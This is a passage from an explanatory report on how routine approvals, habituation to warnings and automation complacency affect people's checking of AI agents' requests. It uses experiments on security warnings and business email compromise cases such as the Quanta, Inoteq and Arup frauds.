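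Detection rates don't show how often people check a machine, so Bagheri and Jamieson tracked people's eyes. To work out how often people should check, they had people look at one part of the screen at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how well they did each task. They calculated that someone who gave the three tasks equal weight should look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds. Volunteers whose machine stayed highly reliable throughout at first looked less often than that, and less often than the other groups, so they were checking too little. But they began to check more efficiently from about the fourth block, and by the eighth they were close to the others. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this counts against complacency, because complacency should get worse as people spend longer with a reliable machine.

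The researchers suggested that the volunteers were responding to rewards. A person with seven failures to find in each block is rewarded much more often for checking than a person with two, and so has more encouragement to continue. The clerk, who may go a year without finding anything, has almost no encouragement to check.

Their optimum is a poor guide for an office, however, because it depends on the share of failures a person misses. It treats missing two failures out of two as being as bad as missing seven out of seven, so the ideal rate of checking is almost the same however reliable the machine is. In a payments office, seven diverted payments cost more than two. If every missed failure does the same damage, a machine that fails less often should be checked less often.

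In the original experiment, volunteers whose machine varied in reliability caught many more failures than the others and did no worse with the joystick or the fuel. This is a simpler sign that the others checked too little. The clerk's checks do take time, so whether they are worth making depends on how that time compares with the losses they prevent.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that a share p of requests is fraudulent, that a check catches a share h of the frauds, and that each successful fraud costs the company an amount L. Checking a randomly chosen request then saves, on average:

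value of a check = p × h × L

A check that takes $2 of a clerk's time and catches 90% of $50,000 frauds saves $4.50 on average if 1 request in 10,000 is fraudulent, so it is worth making. If only 1 request in 100,000 is fraudulent, the check saves $0.45, which is less than the clerk's time costs. The break-even rate is 1 fraudulent request in 22,500.

By this calculation, a clerk at the lower rate would be right to stop checking, even though they would then approve every fraud. A researcher who planted test frauds would record a hit rate of zero and might well call the clerk complacent.

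Some kinds of request can be worth checking even when the average request is not. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is fraudulent, and that every fraud is a change of bank details, which make up 1% of requests. Then 1 change of bank details in 1,000 is fraudulent, and checking one saves $45 on average. Checking all of 100,000 requests would cost $200,000 and save $45,000, while checking only the changes of bank details would save the same amount for $2,000.

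### Attackers choose when and whom to target

The calculation assumes that bad requests arrive at a fixed rate whatever the company does. This is reasonable for an agent's mistakes, but criminals can choose their targets.

Suppose that the company checks every request and still misses 10% of frauds. An attempt to steal $50,000 is then worth $5,000 to the criminal on average, so an attempt that costs $500 to prepare still pays. If the company checks only a share q of its requests, at random, an attempt is worth:

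(1 − 0.9q) × $50,000

That comes to $27,500 if the company checks half of its requests and $50,000 if it checks none. Checks of this quality can't make the attempt unprofitable, even if the clerk checks every request. The attempt would become unprofitable only if the checks caught more than 99% of frauds or the company kept the possible loss from one approval below $5,000.

A low rate of fraud is a weak reason to stop checking. If a company that sees 1 fraud in 100,000 requests stops checking, the average value of an attempt to criminals rises tenfold, from $5,000 to $50,000. If criminals find out, they have good reason to send more, and once more than 1 request in 22,500 is fraudulent, checking would again save more than it costs. The rate may also have been low because the company used to check and criminals preferred easier victims. The formula leaves out the value of that deterrence.

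How much this matters depends on how closely criminals watch their targets. Someone who sends the same forged email to thousands of companies does not know which of them check, so one company's decision whether to check will hardly change how many of these emails it receives. The fixed-rate calculation works fairly well for that kind of fraud, but badly for a criminal who has studied the company's suppliers and can try a small false invoice first to see whether anyone calls.

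A criminal can also time a request for when the clerk is busiest, such as just before Friday's payment run, whereas failures in the flight simulation came at random. Competing work made people miss failures in the 1993 experiment. If the clerk catches 90% of frauds in an ordinary hour but only half in a busy one, a $50,000 fraud attempt is worth an average of $25,000 to the criminal in the busy hour, rather than $5,000. The clerk's average hit rate would then overstate how well the company is protected.

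### When checking less makes sense

Checking less is sensible when the likely errors are accidental, someone has measured how often they occur, and each one does little harm or is easy to undo. A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests to list the files in a folder risks very little. Code reviewers who approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience may also be right to do so, if the work is good.

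People cannot reliably infer the risk of fraud from their own uneventful experience. A clerk who handles 80 requests a day sees 10,000 in about six months. The chance that all 10,000 are legitimate is about 37% if 1 request in 10,000 is fraudulent, and about 90% if 1 in 100,000 is. Six months without a fraud should therefore raise the clerk's odds in favour of the lower rate by a factor of only about 2.5, even though checking is worthwhile at one rate and not at the other. The evidence is weaker still if some of the approved requests were undiscovered frauds.

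People often relax on little evidence. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and they assumed it would be just as safe to do so again after lunch. The same article says that Gemma Innes-Jones, of the firm LR Scandpower, proposed that we stop calling such behaviour complacent and ask whether people failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it.

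If the clerk doesn't know that criminals forge changes of bank details, the company can explain it. But a clerk who knows this and approves the change anyway, to save two minutes on a busy afternoon, is accepting a risk on behalf of the company, which would bear the $50,000 loss. The company should therefore decide in advance which requests need a phone call, and allow time for it.

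## Do harmless prompts teach people to accept harmful ones?

Repetition may also wear down a person's attention without any decision on their part, unlike when a clerk chooses to skip a phone call to save two minutes. Psychologists call it habituation when a person's response to something weakens after repeated encounters without consequence. In the usual account, the brain forms a model of a thing at the first encounter and compares later encounters with that model. The closer the match, the less attention the person pays. The response partly recovers after a break, and it returns when something looks new.

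Habituation would save time and do no damage if it affected only how people respond to harmless prompts. The danger is generalisation, in which someone used to one kind of message also responds less to others that look like it, even ones they have never seen before. The forged change of bank details, for example, reaches the clerk in the same box and with the same button as the sixty legitimate requests before it.

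### Three weeks of app warnings

Most early studies of computer warnings lasted a single session, and many inferred habituation only from people ignoring the warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In their first experiment, 15 people each had a brain scan at the same time every day for five days. During each scan, they looked at 260 images, 160 of them security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed each time they appeared, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling.

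Eye tracking showed that people's gaze came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain also fell with repetition. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up the loss. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. An earlier scanning study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp drop after only the second exposure.

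A person who looks less at a warning may still recognise it at a glance and do the safe thing. Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025), in *When Tuning Out Helps*, suggest that viewers of short videos may stop paying attention to a warning label but keep reacting to the risk, though they have only pilot data.

Vance and Jenkins's team therefore ran a second experiment, this time on behavior. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as charging purchases to their credit card or selling their browsing data. The researchers also told them they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

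The 102 students who stayed in the study saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. At the start they refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% if the warnings had a fixed look and 1.2% if their look varied. These reductions compound, so a student who saw 71 fixed warnings over the three weeks would go from odds of about eight to one in favour of refusing to only slightly better than even. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, although that estimate is imprecise.

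This experiment separates habituation from two causes described in earlier sections. The students installed risky apps without suffering any harm, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. They may also have adjusted to how often risky apps appeared. Both causes applied equally to the two groups, which differed only in how their warnings looked, so neither can explain why one group ended up 21 percentage points below the other. The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings is harder to interpret, because it could reflect students learning that the warnings were false alarms, some remaining habituation, or students wanting to finish the day's task.

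The results do not show whether the students became worse at telling risky apps from safe ones. Vance and colleagues analysed only the risky warnings and did not report how often students refused safe apps, so we can't calculate d′.

### When a harmless message looks like a warning

In the app store, harmless and risky requests came in the same kind of warning. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked whether people who get used to one kind of message respond less to a different kind. They paid 600 people online to look at web pages and say whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a cartoon. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue".

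Half of the participants saw an unexpected message after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. The other half saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes. For most participants, the message was one of four imitation Firefox messages with security implications, two that looked much like the score box and two that looked quite different. The table converts the reported odds into approximate percentages.

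| Message | Looked like the score box? | Accepted with no score boxes before it | Accepted after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very much | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |

People accepted the two similar messages more often after the run of score boxes. The rise for the location request is fairly clear, but the rise for the add-on could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 4.24). Acceptance of the other two messages did not reliably change.

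Vance and colleagues also tested whether people were just tired of clicking. They showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck, and these participants dismissed it no faster after 14 score boxes than after none. General fatigue should have affected responses to the duck as well. The researchers concede that people might still have become more absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

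The four messages are also hard to compare because their requests differ as well as their designs. Websites often ask for a user's location, but a page of Batman pictures has no obvious reason to offer a program. A cleaner test would show people the same warning in two designs. A later, longer paper by the same researchers, also titled *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), comes closer to this. In its two field experiments and brain-scanning study, habituation carried over less to warnings that looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different response. The paper also argues that the carry-over is unconscious, so it may affect even people who can identify the warning.

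Companies such as Apple and Microsoft publish guidelines that encourage developers to make their dialogs look alike, because consistency makes software easier to use. But an agent that follows these guidelines may ask for permission to move money in the same kind of box that appears when a download finishes.

### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

People have also clicked through years of licence agreements outside the laboratory. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. More people accepted when the dialog looked more like a licence agreement, and fewer accepted when the request was polite or the button text made clear that they had a choice. Social psychology research had suggested that politeness would increase acceptance. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that it probably did a little, but that a stronger habit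 of accepting anything resembling a licence agreement outweighed this effect.

The experiment shows that appearance changed what people did, but the role of habit is an inference, because Böhme and Köpsell did not vary how many licence agreements each person had already accepted. A button that presents the choice as voluntary also makes it clear that people can refuse, which could lower acceptance even among people who had never seen a licence agreement. Similarly, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a study of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, found that the position of a cookie notice and the format of its choices affected how people responded.

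People heed many browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing sites. They continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70% of Chrome's.

The large gap between the browsers had several possible causes. Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site and did not repeat the warning, while Chrome showed it on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their security certificates failed, which removed cases where users would probably have turned back. The two browsers may have had different kinds of users, and their warnings looked different and took different numbers of clicks to dismiss.

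Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), tested the effect of design by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. The share of people who continued past the warning fell from 68% to 56%. They estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers, if they included a final confirmation box that Firefox had and their copy lacked. Adding a picture of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user, or restyling the warning in Google's colours, barely changed the result. Of those who clicked the first button to get past the copied warning, 98% clicked the second.

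That last figure suggests that adding an "Are you sure?" box is unlikely to make the clerk think. The restyling result does not contradict the app-store experiment, because Felt's team changed a warning's style once, while the students' warnings kept changing for three weeks.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation. Chrome users were most likely to continue past the most common type of connection error. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 and 2.7 seconds for two rarer types. But many connection warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, whereas warnings about malicious software were nearly always right. People may have learned which warnings to believe, so clicking quickly past a common one might have been reasonable.

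### Login requests that keep coming

Many companies protect accounts by sending a request to the user's phone after someone enters the correct password. The user taps "approve" to finish logging in. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly, hoping the user will eventually approve one.

In September 2022, an intruder who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor did not approve the first requests but eventually accepted one, and the intruder then reached several of Uber's internal systems. The intruder reportedly also messaged the contractor, posing as Uber IT staff and saying that the requests would stop if the contractor approved one.

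The case fits the definition of habituation poorly, though people often cite it as an example. The requests in the burst were all bad, rather than one bad request among many harmless ones, and the contractor resisted at first. Annoyance, or a belief that the system had broken, would explain the final tap at least as well. Habituation may have played a part if months of approving genuine logins had made the tap automatic, but the incident doesn't let us separate these causes.

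With number matching, the login screen displays a short number, and the user must type it into the phone to approve the request. Someone who is not logging in has no number to type, so an absent-minded tap can no longer let an intruder in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended number matching in October 2022 as a stopgap for organisations that could not yet adopt stronger login methods, and Microsoft made it compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

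The method's main strength is that it does not depend on users becoming more suspicious, but an attacker who gets the user on the phone can still read out the number and ask them to type it. The method may also help users pay attention, because typing a number feels different from dismissing a notification. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues proposed to test whether a response other than a click would reduce the carry-over from notifications, and the 2025 experiments suggest that it does.

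Number matching would not have protected the clerk. It confirms that the person approving a login is the one who started it. The clerk was at the desk, answering a real request from the company's own agent, and the lie was in the supplier's email, which number matching does not check.

### From warnings to approval prompts

An agent's approval prompts have most of the features that led to habituation in these experiments. They look alike, they interrupt something the person wants to finish, and approving them almost never leads to visible harm. They can also be far more frequent. Students in the app-store experiment saw about five warnings a day, while people using coding agents can face hundreds of prompts in a session.

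The warnings in the app store varied in content, as an agent's prompts do. Even the students whose warnings had a fixed look saw a different list of permissions with each app, and their refusals still fell to 55%. Vance and Jenkins's team also cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which people dismissed a dialog many times in quick succession and only 14% noticed at once when its message changed. Prompts from agents vary more than a short list of standard permissions, and a long or strange command might be noticed, but a forged bank account number would not, since it looks like any other account number.

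A more important difference is that an agent's prompts concern the person's own work. The students had little interest in the apps they were ranking, whereas people who approve their own agent's prompts usually know what the task is for. That knowledge does not help when a bad request fits the task, such as a request to change bank details just before a payment run. People who answer someone else's agent may not have that knowledge.

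The percentages do not apply directly to an office. More than a third of the warnings in the app store were risky, and the students knew which four permissions to look for. Frauds are much rarer and seldom match a list, so a clerk might catch a smaller share of them. But a clerk who could lose the company $50,000 has more reason to read carefully than a student working for course credit.

The evidence for generalisation is also too narrow to support the full concern. In the 2019 experiment, the harmless and risky messages looked alike, appeared on the same screen and came within a few minutes of each other. It is therefore reasonable to expect that approving harmless prompts weakens a person's response to a harmful prompt in the same format, and perhaps to a security warning in a similar box. A phone call from a supplier has no box or button, so a clerk could approve the forged change in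 the agent's summary and still be as wary as ever when a stranger rings to announce a new bank account.

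## What do business email compromise cases show?

A criminal who forges a change of bank details needs someone to treat it as ordinary paperwork, as the clerk did in the invented example. Courts, police forces and companies have described many real frauds of this kind, some in enough detail to show what the victims saw. In these cases people read the messages and approved the transfers themselves, so none of them shows an effect of AI agents. Where AI played a part, the criminals used it.

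### From a mailbox to a bank transfer

The criminal starts by breaking into a real email account, often a supplier's, or by registering an address that resembles one. A hacked account is more useful because the criminal can read the correspondence and reply within it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign national sentenced to prison for million-dollar business email scheme* describes an October 2020 scheme in which a group gained access to emails between two companies and learned that one had just billed the other more than a million dollars for completed work. Abdulafeez Adebiyi then created a false email account in the name of the president of the company owed the money and redirected the payment.

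A criminal who knows what a company owes a supplier, and when, can write a request in which only the account number is false. The amount is right and the invoice matches a real order, so a clerk who checks them, or an agent that checks them for the clerk, will find nothing wrong. After the transfer, the criminal moves the money through other accounts, often before the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

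In another version, the criminal poses as an executive and orders an urgent or secret payment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined both versions in a 2018 report on nine listed companies, which together lost nearly $100 million, according to the law firm Goodwin (2018). Audit Analytics noted that the fake executives usually wrote to mid-level staff who were not normally involved in such transactions and rarely heard from the real executives. The fake suppliers were harder to spot. They first corresponded with purchasing staff to learn about real orders and invoices, and several victims discovered the fraud only when the real suppliers complained, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

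Habituation is a much better explanation for fraud by a fake supplier than for fraud by a fake executive. A clerk might approve a fake supplier's request because it looks like the previous hundred. But a request for a secret foreign transfer, from an executive who has never written before, looks nothing like the employee's usual work. An employee who makes that transfer is more likely to be acting out of obedience or time pressure than habit.

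### Complaints and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from victims. The table shows the business email compromise figures from its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and averages calculated from them.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
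| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Complaints to the FBI about business email compromise rose by 16% in 2025. Losses rose by 10%, but were only 3% higher than in 2023. Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. Most of the money lost to business email compromise was sent by wire transfer, CyberScoop reported. The FBI had reported losses of about $1.9 billion in 2020 and $2.7 billion in 2022, so most of the growth since 2020 came before companies could buy AI agents to handle their invoices.

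The FBI also counts complaints that mention AI. In 2025 these included 135 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $30 million, or about 1% of the total. That is probably an undercount, since victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write an email or imitate a voice. The FBI has no separate label for frauds that a victim approved through an AI agent, so its figures would not show an increase in them.

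Many victims never report a fraud. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) contrasts $15.9 billion in reported losses from scams of all kinds with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The gap for business email compromise may be quite different, because a company that has lost millions has more reason to call the police than someone who has lost $200. The FBI's total also includes frauds that don't involve an accounts office. For example, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received an email, apparently from the company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million.

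Even complete figures would not show whether staff were getting worse at spotting fraud. The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes reported

The FBI's figures don't show whether a rise in complaints comes from more attempts, a higher success rate or more reporting by victims. Suppose that criminals make a million attempts, 5% succeed and victims report half of those, which gives 25,000 complaints. Complaints would rise by 15% if criminals made 1.15 million attempts, if 5.75% of attempts succeeded, or if victims reported 57.5% of the successes. Only the higher success rate would suggest that people were catching a smaller share of attempts, and criminals could achieve that by writing better forgeries.

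### The wrong Quanta

Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, took more than $120 million from two American internet companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* does not name them, but Fortune (2017) identified them as Facebook and Google. Facebook lost $99 million and Google $23 million, according to CyberScoop. Both bought servers and other hardware from Quanta, an Asian manufacturer. Rimasauskas registered a company with the same name in Latvia and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. The two companies then received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff, with instructions to pay into those accounts.

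Nearly everything about these payments was routine. Both companies regularly made multimillion-dollar payments to the manufacturer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the companies were redirecting money they owed for genuine goods and services, although people often describe the case as one of fake invoices. The forged invoices, contracts and letters went to banks to justify such large transfers. Staff who checked each payment against an order could therefore have found that everything matched.

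The payment requests were odd because Quanta, an Asian manufacturer, seemed to want its money sent to Latvia and Cyprus. Whoever entered the new bank details could have phoned a known contact at Quanta to ask why. Quanta could also have noticed that two large customers were behind on their bills, and the banks could have asked Quanta whether the contracts were real.

Prosecutors have not explained what first exposed the scheme. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*, they thanked the companies and their banks for coming forward promptly and said much of the money had been recovered. Fortune reported that the investigation began with Facebook's loss and led officials to Google's.

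Staff may become used to a long-running fraud itself, as well as to the honest requests before it. In the two-year fraud, the Latvian account would have looked like the supplier's usual one after a few transfers. The same thing happened on a smaller scale at one of the companies in the SEC's report. It paid eight invoices worth $1.5 million over several months and found out only when the real supplier complained about overdue bills, according to Business Insurance's *Nine companies lost $1 million or more apiece to cyber fraud*.

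### A bad phone line

Toyota Boshoku, a Japanese maker of car parts, is a well-known victim of payment fraud. It reported in a short notice to investors, *当社欧州子会社における資金流出事案について* (2019), that a European subsidiary lost up to about ¥4 billion (roughly $37 million) on 14 August 2019 after following false instructions from a third party. Staff realised soon afterwards that the instructions were false. The company withheld further details to protect the police investigation. It did not say whether the criminals had changed a supplier's bank details, so the case can't show how routine the request looked.

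A smaller Australian case is much better documented. Mobius, an electrical contractor, sent its customer Inoteq invoices for A$235,400 in March and April 2022. *Liability for bank payment fraud*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes how a criminal got into Mobius's email account on 28 April and sent Inoteq a message with new bank details. Mobius had done the work, Inoteq owed the money, and the message came from Mobius's own account, so only the bank details were unusual.

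Inoteq's staff were suspicious of the new details, according to HCAMag's *Cyberattack fallout*, and an employee phoned Mobius to check. The line was too poor to hear properly, so the employee emailed Mobius for confirmation instead of calling back. The criminal, who still had access to the mailbox, replied, and Inoteq paid.

Mobius was still owed its money, and the two companies went to court over who should bear the loss. *Be scam aware* (2025), by the law firm Holding Redlich, reports that in December 2024 a judge ordered Inoteq to pay Mobius more than A$190,000. According to another law firm, A&O Shearman, Inoteq lost because it had not done enough to confirm the change and had not proved that Mobius had failed to secure its email.

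Inoteq's staff questioned the right detail in the right request, but they asked the criminal to confirm it. A researcher who recorded only whether the payment went through would wrongly count this as a failure to spot the abnormal request.

### A video meeting with impostors

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in the UK. The sender invited the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator that does not name the firm. Police told reporters that everyone else in the meeting was an impostor (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The criminals had used deepfake software, which imitates a real person's face or voice, to make a recording from public videos. They ended the meeting on a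 pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud after checking with the UK head office. The company began its own inquiries about a week after the first contact.

The World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) calls the Arup fraud a "seemingly routine transfer", but little about it seems routine except that a finance worker was sending money. The request was secret, appeared to come from a senior executive overseas, and involved 15 payments to five local accounts. Colleagues in London could have exposed the fraud at any time if someone had asked them, and the banks might have questioned so much money arriving in so few accounts. Arup's chief information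 officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum that the criminals had persuaded people the transactions were genuine, without compromising any of the company's systems.

The video was recorded in advance, so a question that needed a specific answer might have exposed it. The Hong Kong Government recommends such questions and suggests asking callers to turn their heads. Neither test is likely to stay reliable for long. After the fraud, Greig made a poor live deepfake in about 45 minutes with free software, and a skilled criminal with newer tools could do much better.

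At both Arup and Inoteq, someone was suspicious but then accepted reassurance through a channel the criminals controlled. They needed a reliable way to settle their doubts, which training to be more suspicious would not have given them.

### What the cases can show about habituation

If habituation contributed to these losses, people who had handled more genuine requests should have been more likely to approve a false one. Court and company records can seldom be used to test this, because they include the amount stolen but not how many genuine changes of bank details the employee had processed that month or how carefully the employee read each one. About the closest evidence in these cases is the statement that Facebook and Google regularly paid the real manufacturer.

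Even a full history of the victims would not show whether routine makes people worse at spotting forged requests, unless it could be compared with the history of people who stopped one. Suppose that 95% of the clerks who approved a forged request had already handled more than a thousand genuine ones. That would mean little if the same was true of 95% of the clerks who stopped one. Clerks who stopped a forged request rarely appear in the records, because failed attempts seldom lead to court cases.

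Companies could get better evidence from data they already have. Payment software usually records who approved each change to a supplier's bank details. An insurer or a large company could collect both successful and failed frauds and compare how many genuine requests each clerk had handled in the preceding weeks. The comparison would need to account for differences between the clerks' jobs, because a clerk who handles the most requests may also be the busiest, and criminals may target whoever pays the largest bills.

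The Quanta fraud illustrates how habituation could work but does not show that it did, because a fully attentive clerk with only the emails and invoices might have made the same payments. The Arup and Inoteq cases fit habituation less well, because the employees reacted to the unusual request before complying.

### Phone calls and second approvers

The best-known defence is to phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived. In an earlier Australian case, Factory Direct, a criminal hacked a Chinese supplier's email account and the customer paid the criminal. According to Kennedys, the court concluded that the customer should have taken reasonable steps to confirm the payment details by telephone. Rulings like this decide who bears the loss, but they do not show what share of frauds a phone call would stop.

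Unlike closer reading, a call to confirm a change of bank details can catch fraud even when the clerk notices nothing wrong. If the company requires a call for every change, the clerk will also call about a forgery that looks perfect. This would matter even more if agents made the usual signs of fraud less informative. Calls take time, but they can easily be worth it because bank details rarely change and the possible losses are large.

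The company also needs a rule for when nobody answers or the line is bad. At Inoteq, a failed call led to an email and then to a payment. If the rule had been to pay only after someone at the supplier confirmed the account by phone, the bad line would have caused only a delay. The company also needs to protect the phone number it has on file, because a criminal could ask it to update the number a month before asking it to change the bank details.

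Staff do not always follow such rules. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, several employees in the SEC's nine cases, including two executives, ignored or misunderstood procedures for authorising payments and verifying changes to supplier details. Software can hold a payment until someone records the verification call, but a clerk in a hurry can record one without making it.

Many companies also require two people to approve a large payment, which makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or a criminal who has taken over one employee's account, to send money alone. How much this helps against a convincing forgery depends on whether the second person really checks the request. If, for example, a careful approver catches 70% of forged requests, two careful approvers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

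But two approvers may rely on each other. The first may approve a doubtful request because a colleague will look at it before any money leaves, and the second may see that approval and assume the request has been checked. If each therefore reads only half of the requests, each catches 35% of the forgeries instead of 70%, and together they miss about 42% (0.65 × 0.65), more than the 30% that one careful approver would miss.

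Two diligent people can also make the same mistake because they see the same evidence. If forged bank details look right on the screen, a second person checking that screen will probably not catch them. In the flight simulation described earlier, two-person crews did no better than individuals at catching an automated aid's errors. A company could instead have one approver compare the invoice with the order and the other phone the supplier, with neither seeing the other's decision until both have finished.

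### Name checks and delays

Payee verification checks whether the name on a payment matches the name on the receiving account. Before the money leaves, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank and tells the payer whether the names match, nearly match or do not match. The UK's payments regulator required the largest banking groups to introduce the check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check since October 2025.

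The check should stop a criminal who gives the supplier's name but an account held under a different name. It would not have stopped Rimasauskas, who had registered a company under the supplier's name and opened accounts for it, so the names would have matched. It also can't help when the criminal tells the victim to pay an unfamiliar company and gives that company's correct name.

National totals don't show how much the check helps. According to the industry body UK Finance, British losses to frauds that tricked people into sending a bank transfer were about £456 million in 2019, £583 million in 2021 and £460 million in 2023. These totals include romance scams and false investments as well as forged invoices, and banks introduced other protections over the same years. A better test would compare similar payments made with and without the check, and count how often payers went ahead after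 a warning.

False alarms are likely to be a problem, because many businesses trade under a name that differs from the one on their bank account. Suppose that 1 change of bank details in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that the check flags 90% of fraudulent changes and 5% of genuine ones. Among 1,000 changes, it would flag about 50 genuine ones and an average of 0.9 fraudulent ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. A clerk who has dismissed dozens of mismatches caused by trading names may well dismiss a fraudulent one too. If the check flagged only 0.5% of genuine changes, about 15% of its warnings would be correct, so banks could make the warnings more useful by handling trading names better.

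Delays give people time to find a fraud before the money is gone. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 incidents, and they froze $679 million, or 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. Those incidents included several kinds of fraud, and the FBI could act only when it learned of a theft and knew where the money had gone. Even if all the frozen money had come from business email compromise, it would have been less than a quarter of that year's reported losses from it.

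A receiving bank can help recover a fraudulent payment without relying on the payer's employees to spot anything wrong in the original email, as one of the FBI's successes shows. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon followed false instructions and wired more than $6 million to an account whose owner was also a scam victim. The FBI had warned the receiving bank about that account after a fraud in March, and the bank had frozen it. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions, which turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the money.

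Delaying a payment helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the money leaves. Toyota Boshoku's staff realised their mistake soon after the payment, so a hold of a day or two might have saved most of the money. It would have done little for the company that paid eight invoices over several months and didn't know anything was wrong until the supplier complained. A company can make the delay more useful by telling the supplier about the change of bank details, but not by email alone, since a criminal may be reading the supplier's mailbox.

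Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Such a hold would have helped Inoteq only if someone had used the time to phone Mobius again.

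## Do agents' requests make strange requests look normal?

Inoteq's staff became suspicious because a supplier had changed its bank details, which suppliers rarely do. People also judge requests by signs such as an unknown sender, an odd hour, stilted wording or an unfamiliar procedure. These signs help only while they are rarer among genuine requests than among fraudulent ones. If legitimate agents make them common among genuine requests, even a clerk who reads every request carefully could catch fewer frauds.

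### How much a sign reveals

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that half of the fraudulent requests arrive in the middle of the night. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a night-time request is fraudulent:

chance of fraud = (0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × g)

Here g is the share of genuine requests that also arrive at night. The table applies the formula to 100,000 requests, of which 100 are fraudulent.

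| Genuine requests that arrive at night (g) | Night-time frauds | Night-time genuine requests | Chance that a night-time request is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 50 | 19,980 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50 | 49,950 | 0.1% |

In the first row, a clerk who looks into every night-time request finds fraud in about one in three. If agents raise the share of genuine requests made at night to 20%, the clerk finds fraud in about one in 400. At 50%, a night-time request is no more likely to be fraudulent than any other, so the hour doesn't help the clerk spot fraud.

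The cost of a check determines whether the clerk should then ignore the hour. Suppose a check takes $50 of staff time and catches 90% of $10,000 frauds. It saves money only if the chance of fraud is above about 0.56%, so the clerk should check night-time requests in the first row and not those in the third. But the $2 check against $50,000 frauds described earlier would be worth making on every request in this example, whatever the hour.

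Training people to notice the hour would not help in the third row, because they would flag about 20,000 requests to find 50 frauds and would probably soon stop flagging them. If the hour is the clerk's only evidence, d′ falls from about 3.1 in the first row to 0.8 in the third, although nothing about the clerk has changed. A researcher who measured d′ in the office could easily mistake this drop for fading attention. Asking the clerk afterwards when a missed request had arrived would help the researcher avoid that mistake, since someone who remembers the hour noticed it and decided it didn't matter.

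The sign keeps some of its value if the clerk can tell which requests come from agents. If agents send nearly all of the genuine night-time requests, a night-time email from a person is still suspicious. Criminals could respond by posing as agents, so this works best if agents can prove whom they act for.

### Cover letters after an AI writing tool

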